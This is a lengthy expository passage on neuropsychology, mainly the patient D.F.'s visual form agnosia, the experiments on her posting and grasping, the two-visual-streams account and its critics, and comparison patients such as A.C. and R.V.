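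The narrow reading is more convincing. It explains why E.P. failed in the same way with sentences, where he did not have many objects in front of him to confuse him and the new question was as short as the old one. It also explains why he and G.P. needed more than a thousand trials to learn what healthy people learned in 120 or fewer.

Which reading is right depends in part on what ability the researcher claims to be testing. If the claim is only that E.P. can pick the correct object from a familiar pair, it is true, and a sorting test is an unfair way to check it. Saying that he knows which objects are correct implies that he could use the information in other ways. The sorting test is a fair check of that claim and shows that it is false. The score of 85% supports both claims equally, so a different task is needed to distinguish them.

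Narrow knowledge can still be useful. Squire thinks habit learning helps explain how E.P. could walk around his neighbourhood without getting lost. E.P. had moved to San Diego County two years after his illness, so he could not have been relying on memories of the area from before it. If he knew his route the way he knew the objects, he would have managed well on his usual walk, but a closed road might have left him unable to find his way home.

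## D.F. posts a card through a slot whose angle she cannot report

E.P. and G.P. could see the objects they chose between but could not remember learning about them. D.F. has trouble with objects right in front of her, so most of her tests require no memory.

### What the accident left

In 1988, a few days after her 34th birthday, D.F. was showering in a cottage that she and her partner were renovating in northern Italy. The water heater was poorly vented, and carbon monoxide built up until she lost consciousness. Her partner found her before she stopped breathing. Goodale and Milner write in *Unconscious Vision* that when she woke about a day later, she seemed totally blind, except that she could tell light from dark.

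Over the next few days, her vision improved enough for her to identify the colours and materials of objects, but not their shapes. She recognised her partner only when he wore a pullover in a familiar, distinctive colour. Once she said she could clearly see the fine hairs on her mother's hand, but she could not tell that it was a hand.

Some months later, Goodale and Milner tested her at the University of St Andrews. She could not tell a square from a triangle by sight, though she had no problem identifying objects by touch. Her copies of simple line drawings looked very little like the originals. When she drew the same objects from memory, the drawings were quite recognisable, but she could not recognise them herself when she saw them later. So she still knew what things looked like and could control a pencil well enough to draw them.

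Poor eyesight does not explain this. Goodale and Humphrey (1998), in *The objects of action and perception*, report that D.F. could detect spots of light at least 30 degrees from the centre of her gaze. She could detect fine stripes at normal contrast, but could not report which way they ran. She needed about ten times the normal contrast to detect broad stripes. But Goodale, Jakobson and Keillor (1994), in *Differences in the Visual Control of Pantomimed and Natural Grasping Movements*, point out that many people with far worse visual losses, caused by damage nearer the eye, have little difficulty with the shape tests that D.F. fails.

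Her loss of shape perception was not quite complete. Milner, Perrett and colleagues (1991) found in *Perception and action in 'visual form agnosia'* that she could read many whole words, although she could not make simple judgements of shape or orientation.

### A yellow pencil

Goodale and Milner discovered by accident what D.F.'s hands could do. To show a colleague how severe her problem was, they held up a pencil and asked her whether it was vertical, horizontal or diagonal. She knew it was yellow, but her guesses about its angle were no better than chance. Then she said, "Wait a minute, let me see that," and reached for it. Her hand turned to match the pencil's angle before she touched it. When they changed the angle, her hand matched it again.

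Two good grasps are weak evidence, because a hand turned at random to one of the three angles would be right both times about one time in nine. The demonstration also did not give her the same task with and without a reach, so the researchers built an apparatus to make that comparison.

### The slot and the card

The apparatus was an upright disc with a large slot in it. Before each trial the experimenter turned the disc to a new angle, chosen at random. D.F. then did one of three things:

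- She described the angle of the slot in words.
- She held a card and turned it to match the slot, keeping her arm still.
- She reached out from an arm's length away and posted the card through the slot.

Her descriptions had little or no relation to the real angle, and Goodale and Milner call her matches almost random. A card looks the same after half a turn, so a match can be wrong by 90 degrees at most, and someone who turned the card at random would be wrong by 45 degrees on average. But she had no difficulty getting the angle right when she posted the card.

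Matching, like manual estimation, is a report test even though D.F. responded with her hand, because she was answering a question about the slot's angle. If she had failed only at describing the slot, the damage might have disconnected her vision from her speech. Her failure at matching rules this out, because matching uses the same card, slot and wrist as posting.

She could have posted the card by touch, pushing it against the disc and turning it until it slipped in. The researchers therefore filmed her, and the recordings showed that her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it left its starting position. For the published plots, they also measured the card's angle just before it entered the slot.

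When the researchers asked D.F. to imagine a slot and turn her hand to match it, she had no difficulty. This suggests that she understood the matching task and could hold her wrist at a chosen angle without something to aim at. She failed to match the angle only when she had to get it by looking at a real slot.

The two tasks still differ in that the card touches the slot at the end of posting but not at the end of matching, which later became important to critics.

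A later experiment used a T-shaped object and a T-shaped hole, tilted 30 or 60 degrees from the vertical. As David Milner describes it, D.F. posted the T smoothly on about half the trials. On the others she was almost always wrong by about 90 degrees, the angle between the stem of a T and its bar. She seems to have turned her wrist to fit one line without knowing which line it was. When she reached for a cross, which has no main axis, her hand took much the same posture whatever the angle of the cross. She could therefore guide her hand by the direction of a single line but not by a shape made up of two.

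### Blocks of equal area

In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Efron studied an earlier, similar patient, Mr S., who had also breathed carbon monoxide in the shower and could not tell a square from a rectangle. Efron tested him with rectangular blocks that differed in width and length but had the same surface area. In one set used with D.F., the blocks ranged from 5 × 5 cm to 2.5 × 10 cm, each with a top surface of about 25 square centimetres. They also had the same colour, texture and weight, so a patient who could see only how much white was on the table could not tell them apart.

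D.F. could not tell whether two of these blocks were the same or different. In manual estimation, where she showed a block's width with finger and thumb, her answers were unrelated to the real width and varied widely from trial to trial. But when she reached to pick up the same blocks, she opened her hand wider for the wider ones. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A Neurological Dissociation Between Perceiving Objects and Grasping Them*, called the guidance of her hand and fingers "strikingly accurate".

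Researchers cannot score a grip as simply right or wrong, because everyone opens the hand wider than the object. They look instead at how the opening changes with width, by fitting a straight line:

maximum grip aperture = *a* + *b* × width

The slope *b* measures grip scaling, which is how many millimetres wider the hand opens for each extra millimetre of block width. If *b* is zero, the hand opens equally wide for every block. The constant *a* mostly reflects the margin people leave so their fingers clear the edges.

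Ten healthy women tested by Goodale, Jakobson and Keillor provide an example. Averaged over real and pretended grasps, they opened their hands to 79 mm for a block 25 mm wide, 86 mm for one of 35 mm and 97 mm for one of 50 mm. The slope between the narrowest and widest blocks is

*b* = (97 − 79) / (50 − 25) = 0.72

and *a* is then 79 − 0.72 × 25, or 61 mm. For the middle block the line gives 61 + 0.72 × 35, which is 86 mm, as observed.

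Manual estimates have a slope too, so the same measure can compare report with performance. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, made this comparison for several studies from two decades of work with D.F. The slopes of her manual estimates were close to zero, while those of her grasps were clearly positive, though somewhat shallower than in healthy people. The gap between her two slopes was far outside the range for the controls. Because her grasping was also slightly impaired, this is a strong rather than a classic dissociation by the criteria of Crawford and his colleagues.

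Picking up a pebble takes more information than its width and angle. The finger and thumb have to press on opposite sides at points where the pebble will not slip or twist, and those points depend on its whole outline. In another experiment, D.F. picked up flat, smooth, irregular shapes and put her fingers on stable points, but when she saw two of the shapes side by side, she could not tell whether they were the same. Her stable grip is hard to reconcile with her failure on the cross, unless placing the fingers and turning the wrist depend on different visual information.

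### Where the ability disappears

Goodale and colleagues next asked how long D.F. could use a block's width to guide her hand after the block was gone. She and the ten healthy women looked at a block for five seconds, shut their eyes for two, then opened them and reached when a tone sounded. In one set of 36 trials, the block was still there and they picked it up. In another, the experimenter had removed it and they pretended to pick it up. In a third set, they also pretended, but after 30 seconds instead of two.

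D.F.'s grips for the narrowest and widest blocks hardly overlapped when the block was present, but they overlapped completely when it was gone, even after a delay of only two seconds. The delay alone cannot explain the difference, because she had shut her eyes for two seconds in both cases. She also did not need to watch the block throughout the reach, since in unpublished tests she still scaled her grip to the block's width when the researchers cut off her view just after her hand began to move.

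The healthy women still opened their hands wider for wider blocks, even after a 30-second delay. But when pretending, they moved more slowly, raised the wrist higher and opened the hand less than in real grasps, to 85 mm on average instead of 93. They also tended to open the hand to a certain width and hold it there, whereas in a real grasp the fingers start to close before they reach the object. Waiting 30 seconds instead of two made almost no difference.

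Goodale and colleagues infer that the women were copying a remembered perception of the block. D.F. had never perceived its width, so she had nothing to copy. They think that in a real grasp the brain works out the movement afresh from what is in view. Some evidence for this came from another 12 healthy women, who did not know on each trial whether the block would still be there after the pause. When it was, these women picked it up in virtually the same way as when they had known it would be.

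D.F. has some memory problems, so she might have forgotten the blocks. The researchers checked that she could remember the position of one object among eight identical ones for 30 seconds. She also reached about the right distance after the delays. But the distances differed by 10 or 20 cm and the widths by 2.5 cm at most, so she could have reached correctly with a much less precise memory than she needed for the widths. Milner reports that on a finer test of position, with small lights 2.5 degrees apart, D.F.'s errors were normal when she pointed immediately but three times as large as healthy people's after ten seconds.

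The next experiment is more convincing because it removed the delay altogether. A block stayed in view a little to the left, and D.F. had to pretend to pick up an identical block straight in front of her, so she had nothing to remember. She did slightly better than after the delay, but her grip was still extremely variable, and her grips for the narrowest and widest blocks overlapped considerably. When she actually grasped these two blocks, her grips did not overlap at all.

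### Imaginary fruit and a width of 5 cm

Goodale and colleagues tested whether D.F. was just bad at pretending, or could not set her fingers to a chosen width without an object to aim for. They asked her to imagine a pencil, a hazelnut, a table tennis ball, a tangerine, a tennis ball and a grapefruit, and to pretend to pick up each one. They also asked her to shut her eyes and show widths that they named, such as 5 cm. They then correlated how far she opened her hand with the size of the object or the named width. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

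| Task | D.F. | Healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| Show the width of a block in view | 0.10 | 0.66 to 0.91 |
| Show a width named aloud, eyes shut | 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.90 |
| Pretend to pick up an imagined object | 0.85 | Not tested |
| Pick up the same object for real | 0.98 | Not tested |

The imaginary objects make a rather easy test. A grapefruit is many times as thick as a pencil, and a wide range of sizes tends to raise a correlation even if each grip is only roughly right. The named widths are a fairer comparison because they ran from about 2.5 to 5 cm, like the blocks. D.F. was as good as the healthy women at showing those widths from a spoken number, but she failed to show the width of a block in front of her with the same finger and thumb. So she understood what a width was and could set her hand to one, but she lacked the block's width in a form she could use to answer the question.

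However, a pretended grasp may not test only conscious perception. MacNeil and Enns (2024), in *The "What" and "How" of Pantomime Actions*, describe a growing view that both visual streams contribute to it. In one study they review, professional magicians who pretended to grasp something beside a real object opened their hands much as they would in a real grasp, but they could not do this from memory. If both streams normally contribute, D.F.'s slightly better performance with the block in view is less surprising.

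### From "what and where" to perception and action

Before the two-streams account, Milner, Perrett and colleagues suggested that D.F. had two kinds of damage. One affected the cortex's use of signals from a particular set of large nerve cells in the visual pathway. The other cut off the brain's analysis of edges and simple shapes from some of the systems that would normally use it. Their explanation meant that shape information could reach her hand but not her judgement, but it did not assign these two uses to the two streams.

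At the time, most researchers divided the streams differently. In 1982 Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin had proposed that the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them, a division that became known as "what and where". Monkeys with ventral stream damage could not tell objects apart but could still use a landmark to find the right place, while monkeys with parietal lobe damage had the opposite problem.

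D.F. did not fit this scheme. The width of a block and the angle of a slot are properties of the object itself, so someone who had lost the "what" pathway should not have been able to use them for anything. In *One brain* (2006), Goodale and Milner recall learning in December 1990, while their first two papers on D.F. were in press, that a Japanese group led by Hideo Sakata had recorded from cells in the dorsal stream that became active when a monkey grasped something. Many of these cells responded to the object's shape and size, which are not obviously needed in a pathway for "where".

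In *Separate visual pathways for perception and action*, Goodale and Milner (1992) therefore proposed dividing the streams by use instead. The ventral stream would recognise objects and the dorsal stream would guide movements, and both would process size, shape, angle and position.

The argument starts from what recognition and action each require. To recognise a cup, a person has to see it as the same cup from the doorway and from the table, and remember it for next time. Picking it up depends on its width and its position relative to the hand at that moment. Position and angle change whenever the person or the cup moves, so storing them is of little use. This is why Goodale and Milner think the dorsal stream works only in the present, and why anyone who acts on something no longer in view has to rely on the ventral stream.

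Milner and Goodale also had to explain why monkeys with parietal damage failed to use a landmark in a task designed to measure spatial perception. In *The Visual Brain in Action* (1998), they argue that these monkeys did not turn their eyes and attention towards the landmark. If so, the task measured a problem with movement and attention instead.

### What the account predicts

The most direct prediction is that D.F.'s ventral stream should be badly damaged and the part of her dorsal stream that controls grasping should still work. Brain scans published in 2003 largely confirmed this. The lateral occipital cortex, an area of the ventral stream that responds to the shapes of objects, appeared to be destroyed on both sides. When she grasped objects, an area near the front of the dorsal stream became active, as it does in healthy people. But she also had some damage in the parietal lobe, and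 lack of oxygen harms the brain diffusely. Goodale and Humphrey had already called any attempt to map her abilities onto the two streams tentative.

The loss of grip scaling after a delay was another prediction, and Milner describes an experiment in healthy people that has since supported it. Researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt small areas of cortex. Pulses over the grasping area of the dorsal stream impaired both immediate and delayed grasps, while pulses over the lateral occipital cortex impaired only delayed ones. This is what should happen if a delayed grasp needs both streams and an immediate one needs only the dorsal stream.

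The account also implies that damage to the dorsal stream should produce the opposite pattern to D.F.'s, and that some visual illusions should affect what people report about an object's size more than how they grasp it.

Milner acknowledges that nobody predicted D.F.'s trouble with shapes that have more than one orientation, such as the T and the cross. He suggests that healthy people need help from the ventral stream with such shapes. That may be true, but it creates the same problem that Rickard and Grafman found in research on amnesia. If researchers decide that a movement needs only the dorsal stream whenever D.F. can make it, and needs ventral help whenever she cannot, then no result from D.F. could count against the theory. The evidence from delayed grasping is stronger because the prediction came before the result.

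### Does D.F. see the slot?

The word "see" can mean taking in information through the eyes or being aware of what is there. D.F. must take in the slot's angle through her eyes, since she needed vision to turn her hand the right way at the start of the reach. The claim that she is not aware of the angle rests on her reports, and people can fail to report something they are aware of.

Most of those reasons do not apply to her. She could say that the pencil was yellow, so she had not lost the words for what she saw. She could turn her hand to match an imagined slot, so she understood the task. The real slot stayed in front of her, so she did not have to remember it. She also failed at several kinds of response, including describing, matching, copying and judging whether two shapes were the same. The simplest explanation is that she was not aware of the angle.

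D.F. could have failed these report tests and still had some experience of the slot's angle, because all the responses require a deliberate judgement. A faint experience might have been too brief to support a judgement, or might have arisen only while she was reaching. More report tests of the same kind could not settle this, but her behaviour can be explained without such an experience.

*Accident Vulnerability and Vision for Action* points out that ordinary eye tests also rely almost entirely on what people say they can see. These tests could miss a problem with visually guided movement in someone who reads every letter on the chart. The study therefore measured how efficiently people moved their eyes towards a landmark that appeared off to one side, and compared this with a standard vision test.

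D.F.'s case leaves open whether healthy people guide their hands as she does. According to *Unconscious mental imagery*, the received view is that dorsal vision is normally unconscious. Goodale and Milner go further and call it an illusion that conscious vision controls our actions. D.F.'s case shows that a hand can adjust to a block's width without awareness of that width, but people who are aware of the width might still use that awareness to guide their hands.

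Conscious vision still has a role in action on Goodale and Milner's account. They compare the two streams to a human operator, who chooses which rock to collect, and a semi-autonomous robot on a distant planet, which works out how to pick it up. D.F. could still do part of the operator's job, because she could see that something yellow was in front of her and decide to reach for it.

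## The dispute over what guides D.F.'s hand

D.F. ends by touching something when she posts a card or picks up a block, but not when she turns a card to match the slot or shows a block's width with her finger and thumb. Schenk (2012), in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF*, argued that this difference could explain why she grasps so much better than she estimates. If he is right, her grasping is much weaker evidence for a separate visual pathway that guides action.

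### Reaching for a reflection

Schenk used a mirror to separate what D.F. saw from what she touched. She saw the reflection of a cylinder, which seemed to stand behind the mirror, and reached there to pick it up. When a real cylinder of the same size stood at that spot, she opened her hand wider for wider cylinders, as usual. When the spot was empty and her fingers touched nothing, her grip no longer varied with the cylinder's width, although she could see the cylinder just as well.

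On his account, D.F. still gets some visual information about where an object is relative to her hand, but it is too poor to guide her fingers on its own. Each time she grasps something, she feels where her finger and thumb end up. Her brain can compare this with what she saw and adjust how it uses vision on the next attempt. Whitwell and Buckingham, in *Reframing the action and perception dissociation in DF*, describe this as touch calibrating her visual cues. She gets no such correction after an estimate, so her estimates stay poor.

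In Schenk's account, D.F. carries a better way of using vision from one trial to the next, rather than a memory of how wide the last object felt. If the objects come in random order, remembering the last one would not help her judge the next one.

Schenk also placed a cylinder behind the mirror on some trials and not others, in random order. D.F.'s grip scaling then looked much the same whether the cylinder was there or not, which fits his account if occasional touch is enough to keep her vision calibrated. But the evidence that occasional touch improved her scaling is weak. Schenk compared the change in her scaling with the change in the controls' scaling, which seems to have become shallower, so most of the difference may have come from the controls.

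In another condition, the real cylinder was not where its reflection appeared. D.F. felt the correct width every time but still did not scale her grip to it, so feeling the right width is not enough. Schenk can answer that touch helps only when it comes from the place where she sees the object. His critics reply that reaching for what looks like empty space is not a normal grasp.

### A hidden cylinder that never changed

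If touch calibrates D.F.'s vision, misleading touch should ruin her grip scaling. Whitwell, Milner and colleagues tested this in *DF's Visual Brain in Action*, using a similar mirror with D.F. and 24 healthy women. The participants saw cylinders 3.5, 4.8 or 6 cm wide in the mirror, but in the crucial condition the cylinder they grasped behind it was always 4.8 cm wide, and they were not told this.

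The researchers also tested the other half of Schenk's explanation, using blocks of equal area and letting D.F. pick up each block right after she estimated its width. The table gives the slopes of people's grips and estimates against the width they could see.

| Task | D.F. | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cylinder in direct view | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Grasp behind the mirror, hidden cylinder matches | 0.33 | 0.55 |
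| Grasp behind the mirror, hidden cylinder always 4.8 cm | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Estimate a cylinder's width | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| Grasp a block of equal area | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Estimate the width of such a block | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Estimate its width, then pick it up | 0.08 | Not tested |

With the unchanging cylinder, D.F. still opened her hand about 5.5 mm wider for the widest reflection than for the narrowest. The healthy women opened theirs about 10 mm wider, and three of them did not scale their grip reliably. Everyone's grip varied less with the reflection's width than when the hidden cylinder matched it, because people gradually adjust their grip to the width they feel. D.F. adjusted about as much as the others.

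Touching the blocks did not appear to improve D.F.'s estimates of their width. After 30 trials in which she estimated a block's width and then picked it up, the slope relating her estimates to the actual widths was 0.08, still not reliably different from zero.

Whitwell and colleagues say that D.F. scaled her grip "perfectly well" with the unchanging cylinder, which is too generous, because her slope was about half the controls' average. The controls varied so much that, by the *t* method of Crawford and his colleagues, only a slope below about 0.09 would have counted as a deficit. More importantly, her slope was clearly above zero, whereas misleading touch should have left her with no scaling if she had been relying on it.

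The touch account can't easily be defended by supposing that D.F.'s calibration lasted from the 38 grasps she had just made with a matching cylinder, or from handling objects every day. If her calibration could outlast 27 trials of misleading touch, it should also have outlasted a run of trials with no touch, and in Schenk's experiment it didn't.

### Cylinders were a bad choice

Wider cylinders are also bigger overall. D.F. can see differences in overall size, and in both studies she judged the cylinders better than chance. She might therefore have used overall size to set her grip, without using any information about width that is available for grasping but not for judgement.

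Whitwell, Milner and colleagues repeated the mirror experiment in *DF's Visual Brain in Action II*, comparing D.F. with 20 healthy women. They used blocks of equal area, which D.F. cannot tell apart by sight, and the block behind the mirror was always the middle one. D.F. still scaled her grip to the block she saw, and her slope did not differ reliably from the controls'. She also scaled her grip when goggles cut off her vision as soon as her hand moved, so she was not steering her fingers by watching them approach the block. Her estimates remained at chance, whether or not she could touch the block afterwards.

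D.F.'s slopes were significantly shallower than the controls' in two of the tasks without a mirror, in which she could see both her hand and the block throughout the reach. But these experiments make it unlikely that she needs accurate touch to scale her grip.

### Does a grasp need something to touch?

Whitwell and colleagues still have to explain why D.F. failed when there was nothing behind the mirror. They propose that the dorsal stream controls a grasp properly only if the hand touches something at the end, even if the touch gives no information about width. Without that touch, people start pretending to grasp, and a pretended grasp depends on conscious perception, which D.F. lacks.

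This requirement was not in the original theory, and the researchers call it an important new modification. A change made to fit one awkward result needs other support, and some comes from healthy people. In Schenk's experiment, the controls' slopes became steeper when there was no cylinder to grasp, more like those of manual estimates.

In *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia*, Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015) found that when they removed the object behind the mirror, healthy people took longer to start, reached more slowly, opened the hand less and had steeper slopes. The same changes appeared when people pretended to pick up a copy of a visible object without touching anything.

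They also re-examined the 1994 experiment in which D.F. pretended to pick up a block beside the real one. The blocks were only 1 cm high, so her fingers would have touched the table. Her slope was normal compared with eight new controls who did the same task. This supports the idea that any contact will do, but it also removes some of the original researchers' evidence that she could not pretend to grasp what she could not perceive, because they had counted her variable grip in this task as a failure. It does not affect the evidence from her failures after a delay, when the block was gone.

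The idea that D.F. had no perception to copy in Schenk's empty-mirror condition has a further difficulty. She could estimate the widths of similar cylinders with a slope of 0.65, so she could apparently perceive something about their size, and it is unclear why she did not use it to pretend. Perhaps she used it only when explicitly asked to show the width, or perhaps she had learned it from grasping the cylinders many times first. Repeating the empty-mirror test with blocks of equal area would not settle this, because she would be expected to fail on either account. A better test would let her fingers touch a flat surface at the end of each reach, with no cylinder there. Her scaling should return if the contact theory is right, but not if the touch account is.

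Schenk has since narrowed his claim. In 2014, he and Constanze Hesse wrote that he had never meant touch to explain everything D.F. can do, and acknowledged that it may play a limited role even in grasping. They now treat touch as one of several cues that help her compensate for poor vision. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it no longer explains why her estimates are at chance even when she has just handled the blocks.

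### Slightly impaired from the start

D.F.'s hand movements are not quite normal. In 2012 Himmelbach and colleagues compared her published results from the early 1990s with those of 20 new healthy controls of similar age. Whitwell and colleagues report in their 2014 review that her grip scaling for rectangular blocks fell within the normal range. But she posted the card slightly less accurately than the controls, and she placed her fingers at less stable points when she picked up the pebble-like shapes.

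These impairments can't be due to later changes in her brain, because the data came from the original experiments. The impairments rule out a classic dissociation on those two tasks. Himmelbach and colleagues accept that she still meets the criterion for a strong dissociation, because she was far more impaired at reporting than at acting.

A strong dissociation leaves more room for the argument that D.F. has a single damaged visual ability and that reporting demands more of it. The results for the blocks of equal area count against this. Healthy people's estimates followed the blocks' width more closely than their grips did, with average correlations of about 0.95 and 0.89. D.F.'s correlation was about 0.73 when she grasped and 0.24 when she estimated and then touched the block. If both responses used the same poor information, one would have to explain why the normally more precise response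 suffered so much more. Estimating is not obviously the harder test, though it might still need more of some shared capacity in a way that healthy people's scores don't reveal.

### Damage in the dorsal stream

According to the two-streams account, D.F. has lost a crucial part of the ventral stream but kept the dorsal stream. But her early scans showed some damage on the left side, where the parietal and occipital lobes meet. Whitwell and colleagues' review reports that the most recent scans show damage there on both sides, and that the surrounding loss of tissue has grown.

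Hesse, Ball and Schenk (2014), in *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, asked whether this damage affects what she can do. She and nine healthy women pointed at red dots on a touch screen, about 6, 12 or 18 degrees from the centre. The dots disappeared as soon as they lifted their finger to point. In one condition they could look at the dot before pointing, and in the other they had to keep their eyes on a central cross.

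When D.F. could look at the dots, she pointed about as accurately as the others. She was less accurate only when she used her right hand to point to the farthest dots on the right, an area where she has trouble seeing some dots. When she had to keep looking at the cross, she made large errors with both hands and on both sides. Patients with damage to the dorsal stream on both sides of the brain typically have the same problem.

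Hesse and colleagues conclude that D.F. has damage to both streams that affects her behaviour, so an intact dorsal stream cannot explain why her actions look normal. They think a new explanation is needed.

The reply in the 2014 review is that different parts of the dorsal stream do different jobs. The damaged region helps control reaches towards things seen out of the corner of the eye. The area that controls grasping lies further forward and becomes active when D.F. picks something up. She also scales her grip poorly when an object is off to one side, but this may result from her trouble reaching there. Another patient, M.H., had damage to the same region on one side. He scaled his grip poorly when he had to reach for objects on the affected side, but normally when they were close enough to pick up without reaching.

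This is a reasonable defence of the claim about grasping, but it means that D.F. can no longer be used to show what the dorsal stream does when the ventral stream is gone. The argument now depends on a particular area at the front of the dorsal stream, and activity there on a scan does not prove that her grip scaling needs that area. The magnetic-pulse experiments are better evidence of this, because disrupting the area in healthy people impaired their grasping.

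D.F.'s age at testing also matters because she has lost more brain tissue over time. She was in her late fifties during the mirror and pointing experiments, and a weakness found then may have been milder or absent when she first posted a card at about 34.

### Posting a card from memory

In the 1994 experiment, D.F. lost all grip scaling after a delay of two seconds. Goodale and Milner attribute this to the dorsal stream's lack of memory. In later versions of the theory, the dorsal stream can guide a movement only if the target is visible when the person starts to prepare it. Otherwise the person must rely on the ventral stream. D.F. should therefore do badly whenever she has to act on something she can no longer see.

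But in 1994 the block was also removed from the table, so D.F. had to pretend to grasp it as well as remember it. Hesse and Schenk (2014), in *Delayed action does not always require the ventral stream*, separated these two demands with the posting task. D.F. and ten healthy women looked at a slot in one of four orientations for a second and a half. Then their goggles turned cloudy, and three seconds later a tone signalled them to post the card into the slot, which was still there but out of sight.

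D.F. posted the card as accurately as the healthy women. The researchers measured its angle 2 cm before it reached the slot, so she could not have corrected it by touch. She had not turned the card in advance, since it was still almost horizontal when her hand began to move. But she did much worse than the healthy women when she had to match the slot's angle beside it, with everything in full view. A three-second delay therefore impaired her performance less than removing the need to post the card.

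Hesse and Schenk then replaced the slot with a white bar on a computer screen. The card hit the screen whether or not its angle was right, so the collision gave no information about accuracy. D.F. still did as well as the controls after three seconds behind cloudy goggles. This is further evidence against a general need for informative touch, and it comes partly from Schenk, who had proposed the touch account.

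D.F.'s performance changed when only the bar disappeared and the rest of the scene stayed visible. After three seconds, her average error was about 10 degrees, still far better than the 45 degrees expected by chance. The healthy women in the control group averaged less than 6 degrees. They had become more accurate with the scene in view, but D.F. had not.

The researchers think that healthy people remember the bar's angle in relation to the monitor and other things around it, and that D.F. can't. In *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient D.F.* (2006), Schenk had similarly found that D.F. did well on both perceptual and movement tasks when the information she needed was centred on her hand, and badly when it was centred on an object. This rival to the two-streams account suggests that her difficulty depends on how she has to locate things, and that she fails many report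 tests because they happen to require relating objects to one another.

The posting experiments do not establish this, because people also lost sight of their moving hand when the goggles turned cloudy. The healthy women may have benefited from seeing the hand rather than from landmarks. Hesse and Schenk think this is less likely, because in the first experiment seeing her hand and the slot helped D.F. about as much as it helped the others.

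D.F. also knew in advance that there would be a delay, so she might have planned the movement while the slot was visible and remembered it, or given the slot a label such as "two o'clock". With only four angles, a label would have been easy to remember, but she would have needed to know the slot's angle to choose one, and she could not show that angle when asked to match it. The researchers make a similar argument against mental rehearsal of the movement, which should also have helped her match the slot. In a small pilot test that mixed the viewing conditions at random, she still posted normally when her view disappeared at the signal to move. But the pilot did not include the three-second delay, so it can't rule out a strategy for longer delays.

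Delayed actions therefore probably do not all need the ventral stream. The weaker claim that some do is consistent with the magnetic-pulse study, in which disrupting the lateral occipital cortex impaired delayed grasps, and with D.F.'s failures when she had to pretend to pick up a block that was gone.

### J.S. and A.C.

If D.F.'s results came from some peculiarity of her brain or her long experience as a research participant, other people with visual form agnosia should not show them. J.S., another person with the condition, had damage to the ventral stream on both sides, closer to the midline than D.F.'s. He also could not indicate the widths of blocks of equal area, but he adjusted his hand to objects when he grasped them. His case makes it less likely that D.F. is unique, though it does not explain why both of them grasp objects more accurately than they estimate their size.

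*Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams* (Lederer, Fimm and colleagues, 2025) describes A.C., who was a 29-year-old student when his heart stopped in 2010. He needed about 45 minutes of resuscitation and was left with visual agnosia. Like D.F., he worked out what things were from their colour, texture and small details. He recognised a lemon by its surface and colour, but thought an apple painted black was probably a ball with a stem.

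The researchers gave A.C. and 11 healthy men 52 everyday objects, one at a time. Half were in their natural colours, and the other half were similar in size and shape but painted matt black. In the first half of the experiment, the participants grasped each object before naming it, and in the second half they named it first.

| A.C.'s task | Natural colour named | Painted black named |
|---|---|---|
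| Grasp, then name | 13 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Name, then grasp | 13 of 13 | 2 of 13 |

The healthy men named every object. A.C. also moved more slowly when the objects were painted black, taking about 2.4 seconds compared with 2.1 seconds for coloured ones. The healthy men took about 0.97 and 0.93 seconds. The researchers measured grip as the widest opening of the hand relative to its opening on contact. A.C.'s grip was normal except when he had to grasp a black object straight away, when he opened his hand unusually wide.

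If the dorsal stream guided A.C.'s hand without help, the colour of an apple should not matter much. Lederer and colleagues suggest that colour also reaches parts of the dorsal stream, and that the ventral stream helps people to grasp familiar things. A simpler possibility is that A.C. was more cautious when he did not know what he was picking up. An unidentified black object might be heavy, fragile or slippery, so a slow reach with a wide grip would be sensible. The matched blocks used to test D.F. avoid this problem.

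The experiment also lacks the comparison that made D.F. important, because it compared naming with grasping, and a person who can't name an apple may still see how wide it is. The researchers mention that A.C. could easily match his hand to the slot of a rotating disc. If he did this without posting anything through the slot, he could indicate its angle, which D.F. cannot do, and his agnosia differs from hers in the ability at issue.

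The extent of his brain damage is also unclear. An initial CT scan showed no damage to the cortex. His only MRI scan, taken 18 days after the cardiac arrest, showed changes in the occipital lobes and part of the temporal cortex, but swelling at that stage can make an injury look larger than it is. He later received a heart device that ruled out another MRI. His slow grasping could come from damage to the ventral stream, as Lederer and colleagues propose, or from damage elsewhere that the early scans did not show.

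## Optic ataxia and visual illusions as tests of the two-streams account

Since D.F. has damage in both streams, the two-streams account needs evidence from other people. Researchers have tested two of its predictions: that damage to the dorsal stream produces the opposite pattern to hers, and that size illusions affect healthy people's grip less than their judgement of size.

### R.V. and the twelve shapes

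Optic ataxia is difficulty making accurate movements under visual guidance, without a general movement problem. Rudolf Bálint described it in 1909. *Visual Neuropsychology in Development* gives everyday examples: patients put a fork down outside the plate, take a mug by its body instead of its handle, or point to the wrong key on a keyboard. The usual cause is damage to the dorsal stream.

Goodale, Meenan and colleagues (1994), in *Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape*, compared D.F. with R.V., a 55-year-old woman with optic ataxia. Strokes had damaged the region where the parietal and occipital lobes meet on both sides of her brain. She had partly recovered by the time of testing but still had trouble guiding her hand by sight. Her eyesight for detail, hand strength and finger-tapping were normal. R.V. identified all 20 line drawings of common objects, while D.F.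 identified two.

The researchers used the twelve smooth, irregular shapes that D.F. could pick up but not tell apart. The shapes were based on templates for testing two-fingered robots. Both women judged whether two shapes were the same, and picked up single shapes with finger and thumb.

| Test | D.F. | R.V. | One healthy woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different, matching shapes the same way round | About chance | 90% | 100% |
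| Same or different, matching shapes turned | About chance | 80% | 100% |
| Finger and thumb on stable points | Yes | Often not | Yes |

The researchers scored each grip by drawing a line between the two points of contact and measuring how far it passed from the shape's centre of mass. If the line passes far from the centre, the shape will tend to twist when lifted. D.F.'s lines passed about as close to the centre as the healthy woman's, while R.V.'s passed reliably further away. R.V. corrected her grip once she had touched the shape, so she could still place her fingers well by touch. Milner adds that the shapes often slipped from her grasp.

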